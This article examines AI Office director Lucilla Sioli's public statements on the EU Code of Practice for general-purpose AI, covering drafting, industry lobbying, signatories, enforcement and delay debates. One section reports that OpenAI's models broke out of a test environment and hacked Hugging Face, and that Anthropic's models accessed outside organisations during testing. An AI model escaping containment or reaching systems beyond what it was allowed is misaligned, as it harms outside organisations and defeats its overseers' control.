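# Lucilla Sioli's public stance on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

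## Sioli's role and the drafting of the Code

Lucilla Sioli is an economist and a long-serving official of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since June 2024 she has directed the Commission's AI Office, which organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The Code is a voluntary set of measures that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The same office now enforces that part of the Act, so when Sioli spoke publicly about the Code in 2024 and 2025, she was discussing measures written for companies she would later supervise.

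Sioli holds doctorates in economics from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan and has worked at the Commission since 1997, according to her biography from IHI, an EU health research partnership on whose governing board she sits. Before joining the AI Office, she was director for artificial intelligence and digital industry in DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. The speaker's note for *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a webinar at the Irish policy institute IIEA, lists the development of the AI Act among her duties in that job.

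The Commission announced her appointment on 29 May 2024, with effect from 16 June. Kroet (2024) noted in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that Sioli had said the formal approval would take longer. The new office was a restructured version of an existing unit. It was planned to have 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. In mid-June it had no chief scientific adviser or head of its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The call for people to help draft the Code went out six weeks later. Sioli still held the post in February 2026, when she presented proposed amendments to the Act to a working group of the European Parliament.

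The Office promotes AI in Europe and also enforces the AI Act. Sioli called the two tasks "two sides of the same coin" in an interview on 28 August 2025 with Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (CSIS, *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, 2025). She argued that people and businesses will only use a technology they trust. By her count, three or four of the Office's six units work on AI policy and on funding research and innovation. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

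### What the Act requires and what the Code is for

The Code concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Act, every company that provides such a model in the EU must document it for regulators and for the businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. The most advanced models count as GPAI models with systemic risk. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect them against cyberattack and notify the AI Office of them. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Code.

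These duties are broad, and companies could meet them in very different ways. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, uses copyright as an example. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy but leaves its content open. The Code commits signatories, among other things, to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access. Rightsholders think robots.txt is too weak for this purpose because it was designed for other uses, but they have not agreed on a replacement. The final Code contains 40 measures of this kind in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

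The Commission says the Code creates no new obligations. Companies that follow it have a recognised way to show compliance, while others must do so by other means.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its GPAI rules take effect in stages:

- From 2 August 2025 the duties apply to providers that place new models on the EU market.
- From 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce those duties with fines.
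- By 2 August 2027 models that were already on the market before August 2025 must comply as well.

When Caroli asked about the Code, Sioli gave the first and last of these dates correctly but left out the middle one. A listener could have missed that the Office had no power to fine anyone under these rules for the first year.

### The drafting process

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation and a call for participants. Model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and independent experts had until 25 August to apply. The European Commission promised them "an inclusive and transparent approach". The Office admitted eligible applicants to a body called the Plenary. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September, according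 to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

The Plenary split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. The Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups, and they drafted the Code. Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a repost of the Commission's announcement, lists the AI researcher Nuria Oliver and a specialist with over 25 years in European copyright law as co-chairs of the transparency and copyright group.

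In a typical round, the chairs issued a draft, the working groups discussed it online, and participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs then reported back to the full Plenary and revised the text.

The first draft was due in the week of 4 November 2024. It appeared on 14 November, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. It drew on the consultation and one workshop with model providers, and the working groups considered it from 18 to 21 November, according to the Commission notice reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according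 to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process.

### Sioli on who wrote the Code

Sioli's traceable remarks from the drafting months contain little about who should take part. The abstract of her talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2024, *View of AI from the European Commission* (Sioli, 2024), covers the Office's enforcement role and its support for start-ups. It mentions neither the Code nor its participants, although the call for participants was days away. The webinar summary that the IIEA published in February 2025 covers enforcement and cooperation between national regulators. The Commission's notice of the kick-off Plenary quotes nobody. The AI Office therefore promised an inclusive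 process as an institution, and nothing in these records shows Sioli making that promise personally.

Sioli was more specific after the Code was published. The abstract of her 19 July 2025 keynote, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, lists codes of practice as "regulatory guidance" among the Office's initiatives. In the CSIS interview of August 2025, she told Caroli that the Code was "not a document written by the European Commission". She said that independent experts had written it and that the Commission and the member states had then endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

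Two details in that answer do not match the record, though neither affects her main point. Sioli spoke of 17 experts, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 13, as do the Commission's later questions and answers. She also said that the Code came out at the end of July, but it came out on 10 July. She may have been thinking of the endorsement, since the Commission and the member states' AI Board published their adequacy assessment on 1 August.

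The main point is formally correct. The Commission has since relied on the same division of labour when asked to change the text. In a case that the European Ombudsman took up in 2026, a member of the European Parliament objected that the Code seemed to excuse some providers from the Act's requirement to keep their energy consumption information up to date. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole adequate or inadequate, and could not amend it.

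Still, the phrase "independent experts" describes only part of how the text was written. The AI Office chose the experts, admitted the participants, set the calendar and ran the meetings. During the drafting, the Commission described the Office's role as "pivotal". Sioli did not hide the connection, and told Caroli that the Commission had "identified and appointed" the authors. But her description leaves open how far the Office steered the result, which became the subject of a long dispute.

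### The missed deadline

The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office had planned to present it in April, but by late March its timetable read "from May 2025", and the deadline passed with no Code. Around the end of April, the Commission predicted May or June in a consultation paper on its guidelines for GPAI providers, while the AI Office promised participants the text "ahead of August 2025" in an email, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

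On 12 May, Sioli narrowed this down, saying the Code would come "before the summer". Newman (2025) took this to mean July in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, so the forecast was more accurate than the consultation paper's estimate of May or June. It was also a fairly safe forecast, because the GPAI duties would begin to apply on 2 August with or without the Code, and July was the last full month before that. Companies had just over three weeks between seeing the final text and having to comply with the law it explains.

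The reason for the Code's delay is less clear. Newman wrote that the Commission wanted the Code to match its guidelines on the GPAI rules and was trying to secure the support of major AI companies while the US government was pressing against the Code. This is MLex's explanation, and Newman did not attribute it to Sioli. Early that month, an AI Office official whom Euronews did not name had said the Commission missed the deadline because it had been asked several times to extend the consultations, as Kroet reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*.

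The part about the guidelines fits the timeline, since the Commission was collecting comments on them in April and May and could not have finished them by 2 May. The evidence for the part about company support is circumstantial, but there is a fair amount of it. Meta's head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that the company would not sign the draft as it stood. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code. The unnamed official denied that American companies had pulled back since the change of administration in Washington and called them "very proactive", but also stressed that it was important for companies to sign. If the office shared that view, it had a motive to keep negotiating.

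The official's explanation is plausible, since participants had complained about short deadlines throughout, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole delay. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, participants sent in their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked on the final version in private. More than three months passed between those comments and publication.

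### The dispute over industry influence

*Coded for Privileged Access* appeared on 30 April 2025, two days before the deadline for the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, wrote it with the German group LobbyControl. The two groups argue that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code.

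Much of the case rests on the workshops for model providers. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, were reportedly invited, making up about half of the companies on the list. About 350 other organisations had no access. In the working groups, they had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where others could vote for them, and the Office would normally consider the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible.

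The Commission was open about the workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first one for 23 October 2024 and explained that providers should be able to discuss the Code's content directly with the chairs because they are the companies it addresses. The Office also promised to send minutes to the whole Plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. If that is right, it is a more serious failing than the workshops themselves, because the minutes would have let everyone else follow and answer the companies' arguments.

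A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied rather than Sioli. He told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone who took part had "the same opportunity" to contribute and could use "the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Office's own call for participants, which offered providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". A better defence would have been that the Act allows the Office to involve civil society and other groups in the drafting but does not require it, so admitting hundreds of them went beyond what the law required. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain made roughly this point in comments for the report, saying that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers.

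Some evidence suggests that the access changed the text. In lobby papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be moved from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one. The third draft made that change and also softened several copyright commitments into "reasonable efforts". But the chairs were considering a great many submissions, and the order of events does not establish why they made a change. The industry did not treat the result as a victory either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, said in July that even the final version went beyond the Act.

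The two groups also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission had hired the firms Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, and that the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. According to people who dealt with them, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised the written comments for the chairs. Whoever summarises comments has some influence over what the drafters read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, cautioned that such commercial ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

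Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a sharper complaint about the last weeks of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June 2025, they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until he retired that year, which gives the claim some weight, but the article does not document it. In July a group of MEPs made a similar charge in a letter that one of them, Axel Voss, posted online. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes them asking how the Commission could speak of due process when it had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". These changes removed elements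 of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risk. Regnier's statement about equal opportunities came in the spring, in response to the campaign groups' report, so it does not address this letter.

Several of these MEPs had been worried for months. In March, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the AI Act for Parliament and for the member states, urged the Commission to reject any Code that failed to protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Yet Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who both signed the July complaint, also welcomed the finished Code that month as co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act (CADE, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*). Benifei thought the providers had won important concessions and so had no excuse for not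 upholding the Code.

Academic criticism has continued. In a peer-reviewed study published in August 2026, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that the EU gives technology companies a growing part in implementing the rules meant to govern them. The Code is one of the cases in the study, which CircleID summarised in *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Sioli has described the companies' involvement as an advantage. She told Caroli that they had taken part "proactively" and so knew the content very well, and she gave this as one reason for a degree of trust between the Office and the companies that signed.

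## Signing the Code and how the rules are enforced

Caroli also asked Sioli in the CSIS interview what happens to a company that does not sign the Code, because she had read "conflicting arguments" about it. Sioli replied that the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it still has to comply with the AI Act, and the AI Office will ask how it does so.

According to Sioli, signing the Code saves work for both the regulator and the company. Officials can check whether a signatory is carrying out the Code's measures. "It's like a checklist, basically," she said. If a company uses its own method instead, officials first have to understand it, so they will ask more questions. Sioli said this was not "anything particularly unfriendly", just a different kind of conversation.

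Caroli then asked whether the Commission would trust signatories more and perhaps leave them freer to apply the measures internally. Sioli agreed that it would trust them more, saying trust "goes in both directions", but did not confirm that they would have more freedom. Her reasons were that signing shows a willingness to comply and that signatories had taken part in the drafting. The second reason does not really set signatories apart, because the Office reportedly invited Meta to take part too, and Meta did not sign.

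The checklist comparison suits some parts of the Code better than others. The transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, available on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and an official can easily see whether a company has filled it in. The safety and security chapter is harder to check with a list. An official can tick off that a company has assessed whether its model could help with a cyberattack, but judging the quality of that assessment takes expertise and sometimes access to the model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier made a similar point in September 2026 about the duty to report serious incidents, saying that such reports "are not just a tick-box" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

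### The Commission's written terms

When Sioli said that non-signatories would get more questions, she was largely describing a policy the Commission had already put in writing. On 17 July 2025, when it invited companies to sign the code, the Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on "monitoring their adherence to the code" (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). In its guidelines on the GPAI rules, it also promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail (summarised in Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

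The policy depended on the adequacy assessment. Until the Commission and the AI Board approved the Code, it was a text by independent experts with no official standing as proof of compliance. They approved it on 1 August 2025, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). The Commission published the first list of signatories the same day, so those companies had signed before the approval was official.

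Sioli did not mention that the Commission had also promised signatories some leniency. On 27 June 2025, Google asked the office of Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, about possible grace periods, because the Code and guidelines would appear "only days ahead of their applicability". Kroet reported this in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period*, citing unnamed sources who said the Commission was considering a grace period for signatories. When the Code came out, a source told Euronews that signatories would not have to comply fully on 2 August (Kroet, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*).

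The European Commission confirmed most of this in its questions and answers on the Code. For the first year, if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply fully, and would not accuse it of breaking the Code or the Act.

This promise had limited value, because the Office could not fine anyone during that year anyway. It also left the legal duties in place, which allowed the Commission to publicly deny that there was any grace period. But it still gave companies a reason to sign. The Office was seeking signatures at the time, and in early July it held a workshop to explain the benefits of signing.

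These incentives give some force to the industry's main objection, that the Code is too prescriptive and goes beyond the Act. The Commission is right that the Code formally adds no obligations. But officials who check most large providers against the Code's measures will probably compare other methods with those measures too, and a company that does less on some point can expect to have to explain why. The Code can therefore become the normal standard without being binding.

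### Who signed

The first public list of signatories had 26 names, which fits Sioli's figure of "more than 25", and included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's page had 21 names. Those seven were still on it, so the companies that had dropped off were less prominent. The Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear, but this does not explain why names disappeared.

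Meta and xAI, two well-known American developers, are missing from the main list of signatories. Meta had rejected an earlier draft and did not sign the final version. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission says xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. When the Code came out, it was unclear whether companies could sign only part of it.

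Sioli told Caroli that "the leading providers – like OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, and others – have all signed up". The three companies she named had signed, but Meta, a leading provider by any ordinary standard, had not, and xAI had accepted only one of the Code's three chapters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. Sioli acknowledged the gaps in her next sentence, where she mentioned "those who didn't sign up". The AI Office has since been more accurate, writing in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed.

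### An example with two companies

Suppose Company A has signed the Code and Company B has not. Each has a turnover of €100 billion, and each released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025. All four models are advanced enough to count as GPAI models with systemic risk.

| | Company A (signatory) | Company B (non-signatory) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 model | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | The same |
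| September 2025 model | Must comply from its release | The same |
| September model, until 1 August 2026 | No fines, and the Office assumes good faith if the company has not yet carried out all its commitments | No fines, but no such promise |
| September model, from 2 August 2026 | The Office mainly checks whether the company follows the Code | The Office examines the company's own method and asks more questions |
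| Maximum fine | €3 billion | €3 billion |

The release date matters more here than the signature. Both companies put their June models on the market before the GPAI rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, so they have until August 2027 to make those models comply. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, advises companies to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning.

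For the September models, the Office can ask both companies for their technical documentation, the information they give to businesses that build on the model, their copyright policy and their summary of the training data. Because these models carry systemic risk, it can also ask how the companies evaluate them, reduce risks, track serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Company A can answer largely by showing that it follows the Code, while Company B has to explain its own approach and why it is good enough.

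If the answers are not sufficient, the Office can itself evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before ordering such measures, the Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding against them.

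The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Signing the Code does not lower the maximum. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers to a request, or for refusing access to a model.

### The year of dialogues

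The Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year before its enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, 2025). That plan can hardly have worked as intended, because when enforcement began in August 2026, the panel had only "recently held its first meeting" (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

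The Office mainly relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which companies sent it information and discussed with its staff how to better assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. Shortly before its new powers took effect, the European Commission called the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It said it would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. This is close to the relationship Sioli had described a year earlier.

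Critics doubted that the Office could do more than cooperate. In May 2026, Christoph argued that it had too few staff, citing a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 additional staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Even if all of them joined the 40 people who worked on AI safety in June, the total would be 78, about half of Pour Demain's recommended minimum.

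The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser and opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The detailed rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that can lead to a fine entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they govern (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

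### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the earlier supervision had been "very cooperative" and that the Office now expected companies to have used the time to prepare.

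Virkkunen explained the choice of recipients in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send these questions to others because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. It sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

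This only partly confirms what Sioli said about non-signatories. Virkkunen's criteria were whether a company was already talking to the Office and whether it had published what the law requires. She did not mention signatures. Signing the Code probably overlaps with the first criterion, since signatories have regular contact with the Office. But the Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether non-signatories like Meta got more questions than signatories.

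### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the signatories Sioli named as leading providers, have since come under the most pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act, so his complaint may be about timing.

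The Commission's tone sharpened after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission still said it was in close contact with both companies.

By October, the AI Office had moved from dialogue to formal requests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. This sequence, which the Office had announced in the summer, shows that a signature does not protect a company once the Office is dissatisfied with its answers. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies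 had changed in response.

The Act may not cover these cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and Sioli had told Caroli that "we don't regulate research and development" as evidence that the law does not hold back innovation. Some lawyers think the exemption means the Commission cannot act on either incident. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

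In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is a serious problem for the checklist approach, because officials who cannot verify a company's answers can only check that it has answered.

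Four months without a fine is not unusual for a new EU law. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules starting to apply to the largest platforms, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against any GPAI provider under the AI Act.

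## Calls to stop the clock on the AI Act

While companies were deciding whether to sign the Code, many were also asking the EU to postpone the AI Act, the law behind it. They called this "stopping the clock", after an earlier EU measure that postponed sustainability rules. The requests concerned the Act's GPAI rules, due to apply from 2 August 2025, and its rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which were due to apply a year later. High-risk systems include software that analyses CVs, evaluates exams or assesses loan applications. Some critics wanted to postpone both sets of rules and others only the high-risk rules, so the Commission could reject one request while still considering another.

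### Who asked for what

Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union (where national governments meet), put the idea to ministers in *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a Council note it prepared for their meeting on 6 June. The ideas Poland had collected from businesses and other groups included postponing a law if standards or other tools for complying with it are not available.

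The ministers disagreed about delaying the AI Act. Czechia proposed two years, Germany was open to an extension and Spain warned against deregulation, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Spain's digital minister said the task was "synchronizing our clocks". Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late.

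Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, then said his government wanted any delay to depend on whether the tools were ready, and to cover the GPAI rules too if the Code was late. But those rules would apply in August, and the Commission did not plan to propose amendments until the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, Standerski suggested that the Commission could informally agree not to take member states to court for failing to implement the rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). It is hard to see how this would have helped model providers, since the GPAI duties bind companies directly and the Commission supervises them.

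On 26 June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, urged EU leaders meeting in Brussels to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". CCIA's *AI Act* (2025) gives no end date for this pause.

A week later, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips and Mistral, published a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they wanted a two-year "clock-stop" for both the GPAI and the high-risk rules. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, hosts the letter and lists 58 signatories, including some trade associations. Most are companies not known for building general-purpose models, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour.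 Mistral, which is known for building them, signed the Code within a month of calling for the delay.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, called on 16 September for a narrower pause, covering only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). He thought the earlier stages had gone fairly well, and said the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities".

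### The arguments

The best argument for delay was that many technical standards would not be ready in time. The Act requires high-risk systems to have good data governance, human oversight and robustness, among other things. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning these requirements into technical standards that companies can use to check their own systems. By October 2025 the bodies had published only 15 of the 45 standards needed, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (2025). The alliance, which represents small technology firms, expected nearly half of the standards to be missing when the rules took effect in August 2026, even on optimistic projections.

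Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" This slightly overstates the problem, because a company can comply without a standard. But it then has to work out for itself what the law requires, which is harder for a small firm than for Airbus.

The Code was the missing tool for GPAI models. The chief executives' complaint was fair on 3 July, when the rules were due to apply in a month and the Code was still unpublished. The complaint was much weaker once the Code came out a week later, although companies still had little time to prepare.

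Both sides appealed to legal certainty. CCIA thought a pause would provide it, while Virkkunen told ministers in June that discussing one had "already created much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to engage. Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of the French start-up lobby France Digitale told the news site Sifted, in an article that BeBeez republished, that businesses had been adapting to the rules for over a year and that changing course was "completely contemptuous" of them. Aura Salla, a centre-right MEP, said a short delay might help the EU "get our act together" but that companies also needed stable rules, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says*.

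Standerski warned that a postponement could lead industry to slow its own work on the standards. More than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, wrote in July that delaying or reopening the Act would undermine accountability. They saw no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary. MEP Michael McNamara found a delay acceptable, but told a conference of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

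The chief executives had urged the Commission "to propose" new dates, which it had the right to do. The Commission objected that the existing dates were fixed in law. This is correct, but it doesn't address a request to propose new ones.

### What Sioli said about a delay

Spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave the flattest refusal on 4 July, the day after the chief executives published their letter. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," he told reporters, adding that there was no pause either. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a journalist pointed out that Virkkunen had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide on stopping the clock the following month. Regnier said he would "of course confirm" what she had said. He had ruled out ignoring the existing dates, but the Commission could still propose changing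 them.

Yvo Volman, the director for data in Sioli's department, gave a similar answer to a parliamentary committee on 22 September. "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," he said, as quoted in Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. When MEPs asked whether this also ruled out a partial pause, he said only that the Commission wanted to help companies make the rules work, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*.

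No comparable refusal by Sioli between May and December 2025 has been found. Her documented position comes from the CSIS interview of 28 August, in which Laura Caroli asked her about rumours of a delay. Sioli said that the GPAI rules had begun to apply on 2 August and gave no hint that this might be reversed. She was less definite about the high-risk rules. The standards bodies had until the end of August to report their progress, and the Commission would then judge whether companies could use the standards in time for summer 2026. "We are still making this assessment," she said.

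She also explained that the Commission could not settle the question alone because the date is part of the legislation. The Commission would have to make a proposal, and Parliament and the member states would decide "if they want to postpone the date or not". The headline of *EU to consider delay to AI Act's "high-risk" rules*, in the trade publication The Stack, attributes the possibility of a delay to the EU's "AI chief", so at least one outlet took her to be open to it.

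In her answer, Sioli mentioned only companies asking for a postponement, although Czechia had proposed one in June and Poland and Germany had been open to the idea. She promised news "very, very soon", but six days later Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, reported that the Commission needed longer, partly because member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities.

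Still, her account matched later events better than some statements by her superiors. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Virkkunen said on 23 September that she opposed delaying the Act. By 7 November, Regnier had told reporters that a "reflection" was under way and that the coming package of amendments could address companies' concerns, according to *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Sioli had described the question as open and explained the procedure for settling it, but she had not told Caroli whether she herself wanted a delay.

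### Does regulation hold back investment?

The dispute over dates was part of a broader one about whether the AI Act holds Europe back. Sioli told Caroli that she did not see the Act as an impediment and that there was "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation". She gave several reasons of varying strength.

Sioli's central argument was that trust in AI encourages its use, an idea she also used to explain the AI Office's double role. This is plausible as a claim about demand, but the chief executives were complaining about the cost and uncertainty of developing and deploying AI under unclear rules. A law can raise both customers' trust and companies' costs, and in August 2025 nobody could have measured the balance between them for the high-risk rules, because those rules did not yet apply. Sioli's reasoning also implies that postponing the rules has a drawback, since it postpones whatever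 trust they would create. She did not raise this when she discussed a possible delay.

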